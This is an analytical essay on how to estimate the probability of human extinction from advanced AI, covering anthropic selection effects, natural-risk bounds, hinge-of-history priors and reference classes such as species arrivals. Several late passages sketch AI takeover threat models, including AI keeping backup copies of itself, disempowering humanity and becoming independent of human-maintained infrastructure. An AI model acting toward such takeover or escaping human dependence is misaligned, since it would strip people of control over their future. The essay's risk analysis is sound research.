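Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival. For many cosmic disasters, they could find it by looking at other objects. Some physicists had worried that particle collisions might create a black hole or a lump of "strange matter" that would swallow a planet. This has not happened to any of the planets from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years, and we could still have existed if most of them had been destroyed.

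This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Habitable planets began forming much earlier. If such disasters were frequent, most regions where planets formed late would already have been destroyed, and most observers would live on planets that formed early.

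They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region had survived until then, where τ is the average time between disasters. Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve after a planet forms. But in this model the chance of surviving that further period is a separate factor that doesn't affect the distribution of formation dates, so it drops out of the calculation.

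If τ were under 2.5 billion years, a planet with observers would have less than a 5% chance of having formed as late as Earth did. The corresponding limits are 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The 99.9% limit implies a risk below about 1 in 11 million per century. Tegmark and Bostrom expected better modelling to change their limits only modestly.

The method deals with the selection effect only for disasters that permanently sterilise a planet, so a super-eruption that killed every human but spared the bacteria would not count. It also doesn't cover dangers that arise only with certain technologies. Particle accelerators are an exception because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. Assuming that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, Tegmark and Bostrom put the accelerator risk below one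 in a trillion a year.

### The case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that none of these corrections was necessary. He accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5, which gives the record a survivor should expect if the true rate is known. But he thinks this is the wrong question, because a scientist knows the record and is trying to infer the rate.

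Suppose Earth's past consists of 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. One hypothesis puts the chance of an eruption in each period at 1 in 2, as in the original example, and another puts it at 1 in 11, as the record suggests.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
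| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 280 for the lower rate |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 4 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 for the lower rate |

The middle row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues identified. Among survivors, one eruption is evidence for a rate higher than 1 in 11. But the first row matters far more, because humanity would probably not have survived at the higher rate. The overall factor of 72 is exactly what the record would give if eruptions were harmless and the scientist counted them like heads in a series of coin tosses. Thomas calls ignoring what survival has already shown about the rate a form of base-rate neglect.

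Defenders of the anthropic shadow might reply that we can't treat our survival as evidence, since we could never have observed anything else. Thomas answers with a thought experiment in which Jack lives on Earth and Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill could have found a dead planet, so she can count Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything relevant that Jill knows. He also knows that he is Jack, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so the two should reach the same estimate.

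Toby Crisford had made much the same case two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and another that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger and lives. If survival is no evidence of which gun the player picked, there is no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But keeping the gun gives a player about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for switching.

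Thomas applies the same criticism to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their corrected formula takes it as given that humanity lived long enough to produce observers, and counts only the rest of the record as evidence. But living that long is also evidence of a low extinction rate. Once he includes it, the likelihood becomes e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that observers appear within t years, given survival. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so he gets the original bound again, even if observers always take 200,000 years to appear. The same reasoning raises Tegmark and Bostrom's 95% limit from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years.

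Thomas's argument assumes that people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, even when the event affects how many observers will exist. He defends this as ordinary good sense about chance, but admits that it will be controversial. Some philosophers instead treat themselves as a random sample from a group of observers, and their conclusions can depend on which group they choose. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the full effect returns if there are very many inhabited planets and we count ourselves as a sample only from observers at our own stage of history. With so many planets, some observers reach that stage whatever the extinction rate, so our reaching it is no longer evidence about that rate. But it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for an alien species, or why earlier and later observers should be left out.

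The effect is much smaller with a broader group. Suppose there are two planets, and the risk of extinction after the first period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Ordinary updating on one planet's survival lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. Sampling from all observers on both planets gives 39%. Trammell, a researcher affiliated with Thomas's institute, objected to calling even this difference an anthropic shadow. The difference comes from the doomsday argument, which treats our position among all the people who will ever live as evidence about how many there will be.

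Thomas's reply is persuasive, and the bound of 1 in 870 per century probably needs no correction. The single-step correction would raise it to 1 in 515, still far below a 1 in 10 estimate for AI. The bound would exceed 1% only if the waiting time were nearly fixed and observers were sampled in a very particular way.

The tighter bound of 1 in 8,700, from the two-million-year record of *Homo*, is more exposed to the objection. It is easier to believe that human intelligence needed a long minimum period of biological evolution than that science could not have arisen until 200,000 years after modern humans appeared. The African finds are too recent to help against this objection. If the first 1.8 million years were a strict requirement, and Thomas were wrong, only the last 200,000 would count and the bound would return to 1 in 870. The extinction rates of other mammals, which are less open to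 this bias, would still suggest a lower risk.

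## What the natural bound says about a new hazard

The bound of 1 in 870 per century comes from 200,000 years of exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and disease. Humanity has no comparable record with advanced AI. To see how the bound bears on AI, it helps to split the risk of extinction over the coming century into two terms. Let n be the risk from natural causes and a the risk from things people have made. If the two are independent, the total risk is:

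1 − (1 − n)(1 − a)

When both risks are small, the total risk is nearly n + a. If a is 10% and n is 1 in 870, the total is 10.1%. Reducing n to Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 only lowers the total to 10.01%. Our long survival puts an upper limit on n, but tightening that limit doesn't change a.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explicitly limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years, and they offer no guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face. They conclude that human-caused risks are probably greater than natural ones, but that conclusion requires evidence beyond the bound.

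### The record since 1945

For a new hazard, the record of survival starts when the hazard does. People have had nuclear weapons for about 80 years. If these weapons carried a 50% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving 80 years would be 0.5^0.8, or 57%. Someone who initially thought a 50% risk and a near-zero risk equally likely would still give the 50% risk a probability of 36% after 80 years of survival.

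With the natural bound's cut-off of 0.1, 80 years of survival rules out only rates above 0.029 a year (2.303 divided by 80), which is a 94% risk per century. Going back about 250 years, to include all the technology since the Industrial Revolution, still doesn't rule out a 50% risk per century. At that rate, humanity would have had an 18% chance of surviving this long, which is above the cut-off.

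AI systems have been capable enough to raise the question of catastrophe for at most a few years, so humanity's survival so far is compatible with almost any value of a, including values close to zero.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore turn instead to President Kennedy's estimate, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, that the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through nuclear winter (the cooling when smoke from burning cities blocks the sun), the lower of Kennedy's odds implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year. That is more than four times their most conservative bound on natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year, and more than 250 times the 1 in 870,000 they get from the record of the genus *Homo*.

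The calculation compares the worst year of the nuclear age with a long-run average, which exaggerates the difference. If 1962 was the only dangerous year of the past 80, the average risk over the period was about 1 in 240,000 a year, or 1 in 2,400 per century. That is still above the *Homo* bound of 1 in 8,700, but below 1 in 870. The result also depends on the assumed one-in-a-thousand figure. The example makes it plausible that one human-made hazard rivals all the natural ones combined, but it doesn't establish a gap of several orders of magnitude. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of anthropogenic risk rely far more on speculation.

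### Natural hazards that people make worse

Some hazards are partly natural and partly human-made. Modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than it would have spread in the past, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The natural bound is still a useful baseline for these hazards.

In the past, all natural causes together carried an extinction risk of at most 1 in 14,000 a year, on the most conservative bound. If natural disease alone now carries a risk of more than 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk from disease by more than 14, or by more than 870 on the *Homo* bound. Anyone who claims the risk is that high needs to explain what could have increased it so much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also make the general point that if a hazard's present risk is more than twice the bound, most of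 it must come from human activity, because the natural part can't exceed the bound.

Ord's estimate for natural pandemics needs no such multiplication. He told Wiblin and colleagues that modern conditions have also made people safer, since they now understand germs, have antibiotics, know how to quarantine the sick and live across much more of the world. He was unsure whether these changes raise or lower the risk overall, and left it at about 1 in 10,000 per century. His figure for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is more than 300 times higher, mainly because somebody could be trying to kill everyone. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and it favours deadliness only when that helps them spread. A weapons programme or a murderous cult could select for deadliness directly.

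AI has no such natural baseline. Our ancestors never faced a weaker version of it that modern conditions could have amplified, so all of its risk belongs to the anthropogenic term.

### Using the natural rate as a prior for AI

Someone could accept all this and still use the natural extinction rate as the prior for the coming century. On this view, humanity's survival for 2,000 centuries is evidence about extinction from any cause, and the arguments about AI have to be strong enough to outweigh that prior.

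Those arguments must be stronger when the starting estimate is lower. The table below gives the Bayes factor needed to reach a 1% or a 10% risk from four of the natural figures.

| Starting probability per century | Origin of the figure | Factor needed for 1% | Factor needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Ord's best guess for natural risk | 101 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 8,700 | Record of *Homo*, 0.1 cut-off | 88 | 967 |
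| 1 in 870 | 200,000-year record, 0.1 cut-off | 8.8 | 97 |
| 1 in 145 | 200,000-year record, one-in-a-million cut-off | 1.5 | 16 |

The factor needed for a 10% risk differs almost seventyfold between the top and bottom rows. The lower three rows start from upper bounds, so a person who takes this approach should use the top row's starting value or an even lower one.

The best argument for doing so is that AI may be just the latest of many surprises. Over 200,000 years people met new diseases, entered new continents and invented new weapons, and none of this drove them extinct. The survival record covers all of those surprises, including the ones nobody has identified.

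The survival record limits only the average risk per century, so a danger that appeared in the last century could be very large without conflicting with it. Using that average as a prior for this century means treating the century as a random draw from the 2,000 in the record, even though we know it has a danger that nearly all the others lacked.

A defender of the natural prior could reply that this knowledge is part of the evidence, and that its Bayes factor should be worked out like any other. Suppose a species builds advanced AI in one century out of 2,000, and that this century carries a 10% extinction risk while every other carries 1 in 10,000. The average over all centuries is then about 1 in 6,700. Learning that one lives in the AI century raises the risk from 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 10, which is a Bayes factor of about 740. The factor is this large only because of the 10% assumed at the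 start. If the assumed risk had been 1 in 10,000 for the AI century as well, the factor would have been 1. Working out the Bayes factor therefore requires a separate estimate of the risk from AI.

### Treating AI as a separate term

The alternative is to give AI its own prior from the beginning. If a wooden barn has stood for 200 years without burning down, that is good evidence that lightning rarely sets fire to it. If the farmer then installs a boiler, anyone estimating how often boilers explode would look for evidence about boilers rather than use the lightning record.

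A 10% risk from AI is compatible with a natural extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, and so is a 0.01% risk. Defending either estimate doesn't require refuting the natural rate. The large Bayes factors in the table measure how far apart two estimates are, and only someone who has a reason to start from the natural rate would need evidence that strong to move to the higher one.

Giving AI its own term does not settle which probability to start from. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* describes people who seem to start near 50% and look for evidence to lower the figure, asking how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. The essay's author starts low and expects others to argue the figure up. Two people with such different starting points can read the same evidence and remain far apart. Various reference classes give priors between these positions,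 and those priors also differ widely.

The barn's record does contain some information about the boiler. If sparks have landed on the timber for 200 years without setting it alight, the wood must be fairly hard to ignite, whatever the source of the next spark. Humanity's past is similar evidence of resilience. The extinction risk from any hazard is the chance that the disaster happens multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it happens. People survived Toba and several ice ages in small numbers and with simple tools, which suggests that the second chance is low for shocks to the climate and the food supply. An AI accident that shut down power grids or ruined harvests would be a shock of this kind, so the natural record is a reason to expect survivors.

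The natural bound is much weaker evidence about a system that keeps acting after the first blow, because natural hazards such as asteroids don't pursue survivors. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, points out that AI systems in open conflict with humans might be immune to biological weapons, be able to keep backup copies of themselves, and need very different things to survive. Humans would also have advantages, since they built most of the world's infrastructure for their own use.

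Resilience also offers little protection against disempowerment. Carlsmith's report notes that no single human rules the world, and yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. They survived the arrival of a more capable species but lost control of their future. The natural record is therefore a better reason to lower estimates of extinction from AI than to lower estimates of existential catastrophe in general.

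### How safe AI would have to be

The same numbers can be worked backwards. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that people build AI more capable than themselves this century, as Ord assumes in his own estimate. For the extinction risk from AI to be no higher than 1 in 10,000, the risk if such AI arrives can be at most 1 in 5,000:

1/2 × 1/5,000 = 1/10,000

If the chance of arrival is 90%, the limit on conditional risk is 1 in 9,000, and if the chance is 10%, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The looser natural bounds would be easier to match. With a 50% chance of arrival, keeping AI risk below 1 in 870 requires a conditional risk of at most 1 in 435, and keeping it below 1 in 145 requires about 1 in 73.

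A risk of 1 in 5,000 means that if 5,000 civilisations like ours each built an AI more capable than humanity, about one would die out as a result. People usually become this confident that something is safe through repeated trials. With a flat prior over the failure rate, it takes about 5,000 trials without a failure to bring the average estimate down to 1 in 5,000. There is no such series of trials for such AI.

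Good theory can sometimes replace repeated trials. Physicists could be calm about particle accelerators because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. But nobody has found a natural process that has repeatedly created the same hazards as AI, and engineers cannot yet calculate a safety margin for an AI system as they can for a bridge.

A long chain of requirements is a more promising route to a low estimate. If extinction needs four things to go wrong, each with a 12% chance given the ones before it, the overall probability is about 1 in 5,000, and no single step requires extreme confidence. The danger is treating the steps as independent when one underlying mistake could cause all four.

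Anyone who gives a very low estimate also has to allow for errors in the reasoning behind it. Someone might have an argument that AI is perfectly safe, be 99% sure it is sound, and put the risk at 5% if it is not. Their overall conditional risk is then 1% of 5%, or 1 in 2,000, which is already above the limit.

The requirement is easier to meet for extinction alone. Someone could accept Ord's one-in-five chance of losing control to such AI and still put extinction at 1 in 5,000, if they thought only one in a thousand losses of control would kill everyone. That would still be a strong claim about how AI systems would treat people after taking over.

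Carlsmith found a milder version of this problem in one of his own estimates. In a May 2023 essay, he recalls once putting the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of people developing sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if the systems are developed. He realised that he would be far more worried than that if he were actually facing machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

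His reasoning depends on trusting the reaction he expects to have. He notes that people who fear flying feel sure, once on board, that the plane will crash, but that expecting this feeling is no reason to raise their estimate the day before. The exercise still shows what a low total implies. Someone who puts AI extinction at 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the system arrives at one in two, must expect, on average, to put extinction at only 1 in 5,000 once the system exists.

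None of this supports a figure as high as 10%. Someone who puts the conditional risk at 1 in 500 gets a total risk of 1 in 1,000, and the reverse calculation doesn't show that this is unreasonable. It does show that the natural rate is not a neutral default for AI, because an estimate that low requires a positive case for safety.

### The hinge of history

The most serious case for starting with a low estimate is that our own century is unlikely to be the decisive one, an argument that has little to do with asteroids. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". William MacAskill (2020) argued in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this is probably false.

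MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time. He tests the claim that we live at the hinge of history, meaning that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. A well-known view of AI, held by Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, implies this claim. They argue that superintelligence could arrive within decades or centuries, and that its goals or those of the people controlling it would then determine the rest of the future. If the hinge-of-history claim is very unlikely, so is this view of AI.

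His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. A random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest people. By the same reasoning, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the chance falls to 1 in a million trillion.

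Getting from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. For comparison, MacAskill says a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard 100 as decisive. The case for AI catastrophe consists mostly of informal arguments, and he could not see how they could be millions of times stronger evidence than a trial.

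He adds that the conclusion is suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but a perfect sequence, unlike a jumbled one, gives people reason to doubt the shuffle because it has an obvious alternative explanation. Faulty reasoning is just as obvious an explanation when people conclude that they live at the most important moment in history. The present is more vivid to them than the past or future, and those who want more done about extinction have a motive to exaggerate how important the present is.

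#### Ord's reply

MacAskill first made the argument in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, using centuries instead of people. He suggested a prior of about 1 in 100,000 that this century is the most influential. After considering the evidence, he raised the probability to between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up". In the comments, Ord agreed that the evidence could not overcome such a low prior, but he thought the prior was wrong.

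Ord objects that some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct this century, it can't go extinct in the next, so later centuries should get a smaller share of the probability than earlier ones. He proposed Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a flat prior over the chance of the event in each period. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Humanity has survived 2,000 centuries, so its chance of extinction in the next is about 1 in 2,000. Using the Jeffreys prior instead gives about 1 in 4,000.

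These figures are almost the same as those the two priors gave for natural extinction, because both calculations start from an unknown constant rate and 2,000 centuries without the event. Ord then counted human lives instead of years, which he thinks is better. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so on that count the chance of a decisive event in the next century is about 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the Jeffreys prior.

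Counting lives instead of years raises the figure a hundredfold, so the choice needs a reason. There is a fairly good reason to count lives for the anthropogenic term, since more people make more discoveries and more weapons. Asteroid strikes don't become more frequent as the population grows, so the natural term should still be measured in years.

MacAskill objected that Ord's rule would make the first human 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. With exactly three people, the rule gives a total chance of only three quarters that one of them is the most influential, though one of them must be. The result also changes with the starting date, which could be the Industrial Revolution or the origin of mammals. And if the rule gives the same prior to a permanent fascist future and a permanent utilitarian one, adding more possibilities will soon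 make it almost certain that one of these futures happens.

Ord answered that he meant the rule for events that prevent their own repetition, and would not use it for contests like strength, where the size of the population is known. He also accepted that each type of event needs some adjustment. But he thought MacAskill's prior proved too much, because it almost rules out extinction in the next century before anyone has looked at the evidence, and does so only by assuming a very long future.

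MacAskill conceded that earlier generations should get more weight, though he thought Ord gave them far too much. That concession can have a large effect. Suppose a trillion trillion people will live and the most influential million are all among the first 100 billion. A random person has only a one-in-ten-trillion chance of being born that early, but we know that we were born at about that point. Knowing this raises the probability that we are among the million from 1 in a million trillion to 1 in 100,000, so the date alone can provide a Bayes factor in the trillions. The real disagreement is over whether the most influential people do live early, and arguments about AI are relevant to that.

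#### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a deeper problem with MacAskill's hypothesis, which assumes that humanity will have an enormous future. If we knew the hypothesis to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because we would already know that humanity survives. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is unusually uncertain.

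Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, which is true even if there is a fair chance of early extinction. But the self-sampling assumption then gives a very different prior. If N is the number of people to come, in millions, the chance of being among the top million is the average of 1/N, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average of N.

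If the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, N is 7,700. A 10% chance of this would alone contribute 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the average. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of 1 in a million trillion.

A prior of 1 in 77,000 still looks low, but mostly because the question is about a million people out of 7.7 billion. If the question is instead whether this century is the most influential of those still to come, a 10% chance that it is the last makes the prior at least 10%. The prior therefore depends on how likely extinction is, so it can't be used to show that extinction is unlikely.

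MacAskill could still argue against the combined claim that this century is decisive and that a vast future follows. Many people who worry about AI believe both, and the self-sampling assumption still counts against the combination. But this challenges their belief in a vast future more than their estimate of the danger. The argument doesn't affect someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and expects humanity to last only a few more centuries in any case.

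His suspicion of the reasoning holds up better, because it doesn't depend on how many people there will be, and those who make high estimates sometimes share it. Carlsmith admits in his report that the scenario he describes feels like "a very specific way things could go". That is a good reason to discount informal arguments about AI, perhaps heavily. The size of the discount depends on how often such arguments have been right in the past. MacAskill mentions old fears about trains, bicycles and nuclear power in his blog post, but he calls these anecdotes and says he would like to see a proper study.

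He has since become less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said he had been comparing two styles of prediction since 2017. One assumes that broad trends will continue, and the other works from the mechanisms behind them. He thought the second had better predicted the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He also thought the evidence about AI had changed radically, since models were already doing well on tests of machine-learning research. He kept no formal score, so his comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, but it shows how far he has moved from relying on his own argument.

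### Very small probabilities

Some sceptics put the risk from AI well below the natural rate. Carlsmith's essay discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who once estimated it at one in five million and later said even that was too high. Thorstad also doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate the risk at all, and Carlsmith suspects this is the more important disagreement.

A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might have in future, weighted by how likely each is. So there is at most a 1 in x chance that their probability will ever grow x times larger. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million should be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence will ever raise their estimate to 0.2%, which is 10,000 times higher.

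The same rule applies to someone who adopts the natural rate of 1 in 10,000 for AI. They should think there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1%, and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will ever rise to 10%. Many people who quote such figures would probably admit that a frightening demonstration, or a change of mind among experts they respect, could raise their estimate to 1%. If they think either has at least a one-in-ten chance of happening, their present estimate should be at least 0.1%.

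Carlsmith is careful not to make too much of this, because people are bad at choosing between absurdly small numbers. He imagines someone pressed to say how likely it is that the next president will be a potato, who answers one in 10^50 and then, on reflection, one in 10^40. Under the rule, a change that large should almost never happen. He also applies the rule to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

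The rule tests whether a person's beliefs fit together, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it. Under the rule, he should have thought such a large increase less than 50% likely beforehand. He wasn't sure that new evidence justified the whole change, and he acknowledged that the first estimate may have been a mistake.

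## Other reference classes and the priors they give

Someone who rejects the natural extinction rate as a prior for AI still needs a prior. Good forecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened and adjust from there. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies this method to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work. It collects frequencies from several reference classes that the arrival of AGI might belong to. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, the prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

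### How he combined the classes

Five of the classes bear on extinction. The table gives his averages for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance that asteroids, biological attacks and similar threats kill everyone | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier technologies | Inventions that people might once have feared would cause extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
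| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Product defects | Share of cars, drugs and meat with serious faults | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| **All five, with his weights** | | **3.8%** | **0.03%** |

The geometric mean multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so very small numbers lower it greatly. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next smallest estimate, which is why existing AI systems have a higher figure in the last column. Over all the classes, the choice of average changes the prior more than a hundredfold.

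The arithmetic mean seems the better choice, because the classes are rival views of what superhuman AI would be like. Someone who gives a 50% chance that it would be like a new species, with a 6.7% risk, has to put the total risk at 3.3% or more, even if the alternative carries no risk. Geometric means make more sense for combining several people's noisy estimates of the same quantity.

He set the weights by his own judgement, giving the most to the arrival of a more capable species, the next most to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. The rate of serious product defects depends on what counts as serious. Regulators and manufacturers eventually recall 58.5% of car models for some defect, but only 1.35% of new drugs leave the market over safety. Reported AI incidents involve so few deaths that none of the distributions he tried passed a goodness-of-fit test.

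Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and does not want anyone to treat the priors as final. He said in replies to comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* that his own final probabilities were higher. Several of the fifty-year figures start from the arrival of superhuman AI, so reading them as estimates for 2070 assumes that it arrives very soon.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated what share of the resources now available to people AGI would control, using examples such as humanity's share of the world's land and the size of governments and corporations. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. These shares are not probabilities of disempowerment, because AI could run much of the economy while people still decided what it did. He expects the existential risk to be between his extinction figures and these shares. Ord's 10%,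 which includes disempowerment, falls between the two sets of averages.

### Known extinction threats

The lowest priors come from treating AI as another threat that people have argued could kill everyone. Freitas-Groff included only threats with estimates based at least partly on data, which left out Ord's figures because they rely more on intuition. The average estimate is about 1 in 19,000 over fifty years. The highest, about 1 in 1,800, is for bioterrorism and comes from extending the pattern of past attacks, studied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, to an attack that kills 8 billion people.

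The case for this class is that extinction is hard to bring about by any route. It requires nearly everyone to die at around the same time, which ÓhÉigeartaigh notes would take something historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented. Freitas-Groff also suspects that an educated reader who knew only the written arguments about asteroids, volcanoes and AI would find the three risks about equally worrying.

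He nevertheless expects these figures to be too low for AI, since a system pursuing goals could be better at killing everyone than an accident would be. His selection of threats also makes them too low, because requiring data favours old hazards over new ones. Many of the entries are asteroids, exploding stars and other dangers that humanity has already survived for 2,000 centuries, and to that extent the class repeats the natural extinction rate. It also includes some human-made threats, such as nuclear war and synthetic biology, but the estimates for those depend much more on assumptions.

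### Earlier technologies

AI is a technology, and no technology has yet caused human extinction. Let p be the chance that a threatening technology causes extinction, and suppose n of them have come and gone without doing so. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the Jeffreys prior for an event that either happens or doesn't. Its density is proportional to:

p^(−0.5) (1 − p)^(−0.5)

The average of this prior is 50%, although most of its weight is near 0 and near 1. The chance that all n technologies turn out safe is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the two gives:

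p^(−0.5) (1 − p)^(n − 0.5)

This is a Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) distribution. The average of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the chance that the next threatening technology causes extinction is:

0.5/(n + 1)

Ord's figure of 1 in 4,000 per century came from the same formula, with n set to 2,000 centuries. Counting technologies instead of centuries makes n much smaller and the estimate much larger. Freitas-Groff used three ways of counting from a list of historic inventions, and the values of n below follow from his results.

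| Method of counting | n | Chance of extinction from the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.6% |
| Distinct categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% |
| Share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening, applied to past inventions | about 7 | 6.3% |

The tenfold spread comes entirely from deciding what counts as one technology. The formula treats each technology as an independent test of the same unknown p, which favours broader categories, since surviving a slightly better atomic bomb a few years after the first is hardly an independent test. But someone still has to draw the boundaries between categories and decide which inventions would have looked threatening at the time.

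The starting assumption matters even more. The formula gives 50% when n is zero. That falls to 5% after nine safe technologies and about 0.6% after 81. Someone who started at 1% with an equally weak prior, Beta(0.01, 0.99), would end at 0.1% after nine technologies and about 0.01% after 81. Most of the 5% comes from starting at 50%. Freitas-Groff accepts this, and thinks the result should be treated as an upper bound because it ignores everything else known about human survival.

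A short record can't rule out high values of p either. If each technology had a 40% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1% chance of surviving all nine. With 81 technologies, a 5.5% chance of extinction from each would give the same 1% chance of survival.

The figures are also too low, because the formula counts each technology as a completed test when some of the tests are still going on. Nuclear weapons have existed for 80 years, but as the earlier calculation showed, 80 years without extinction is compatible with a very high risk per century.

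### The arrival of a more capable species

People who worry about AI often compare humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans do. Freitas-Groff tried to turn the comparison into a frequency. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, and 67% of genera died out in the millennia after humans reached them. He also projected, from the number of mammal species now threatened, that about 16% of all mammal species will be gone within a century.

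These figures are alarming if AI is to us as humans were to mammoths. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff found no evidence that any other ape had driven a species to extinction. He therefore divided the losses by the number of species that might count as intelligent newcomers.

| Losses attributed to humans | Undivided | Divided among 8 great apes | Divided among 450 primates |
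|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| All mammal species, projected | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The division estimates what happens when a typical clever animal appears, which may not be the right question. Superhuman AI is by definition more capable than humans, the one ape that did cause mass extinctions, so the arrival of the orangutan is poor evidence about the effects of such AI. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that AI could be more dangerous than his averages suggest, because humans are both the most intelligent species and the most destructive.

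There is some case for dividing, though, because intelligence alone has usually not been enough for dominance. Carlsmith's report notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. If humans became dominant because of language, culture or numbers, an AI would need an equivalent of those as well.

Freitas-Groff also included mammals that people introduced to islands. These mammals may be no smarter than the local animals, but they have abilities the local animals have never faced. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no measurable effect.

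#### Why the large animals died out

The comparison is useful only if whatever killed the megafauna could have a counterpart in AI. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, looked into the causes in his essay *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, relying mainly on a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky. They concluded that humans set off the extinctions in many parts of the world and that a changing climate made them worse. Humans hunted the animals, burned their habitats and brought dogs and rats with them. In Eurasia, climate was probably the main cause.

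Most predators don't exterminate their prey. The prey evolve defences, and if they become rare anyway, the predators starve and the prey recover. But when humans arrived in Australia and the Americas, the prey there had not evolved defences against them. Humans also ate so many other things that they could hunt one species to extinction without going hungry. This account fits the losses, which Freitas-Groff puts at 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors.

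Steinhardt concludes from this that for one species to wipe out another, the victim must have had no chance to adapt, and the newcomer must not depend on the victim for survival. Superhuman AI would probably meet the first condition, especially if it arrived quickly. The second is more doubtful because AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs, and as long as people supply these, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. So the comparison becomes much more worrying if machines can one day maintain their own industry.

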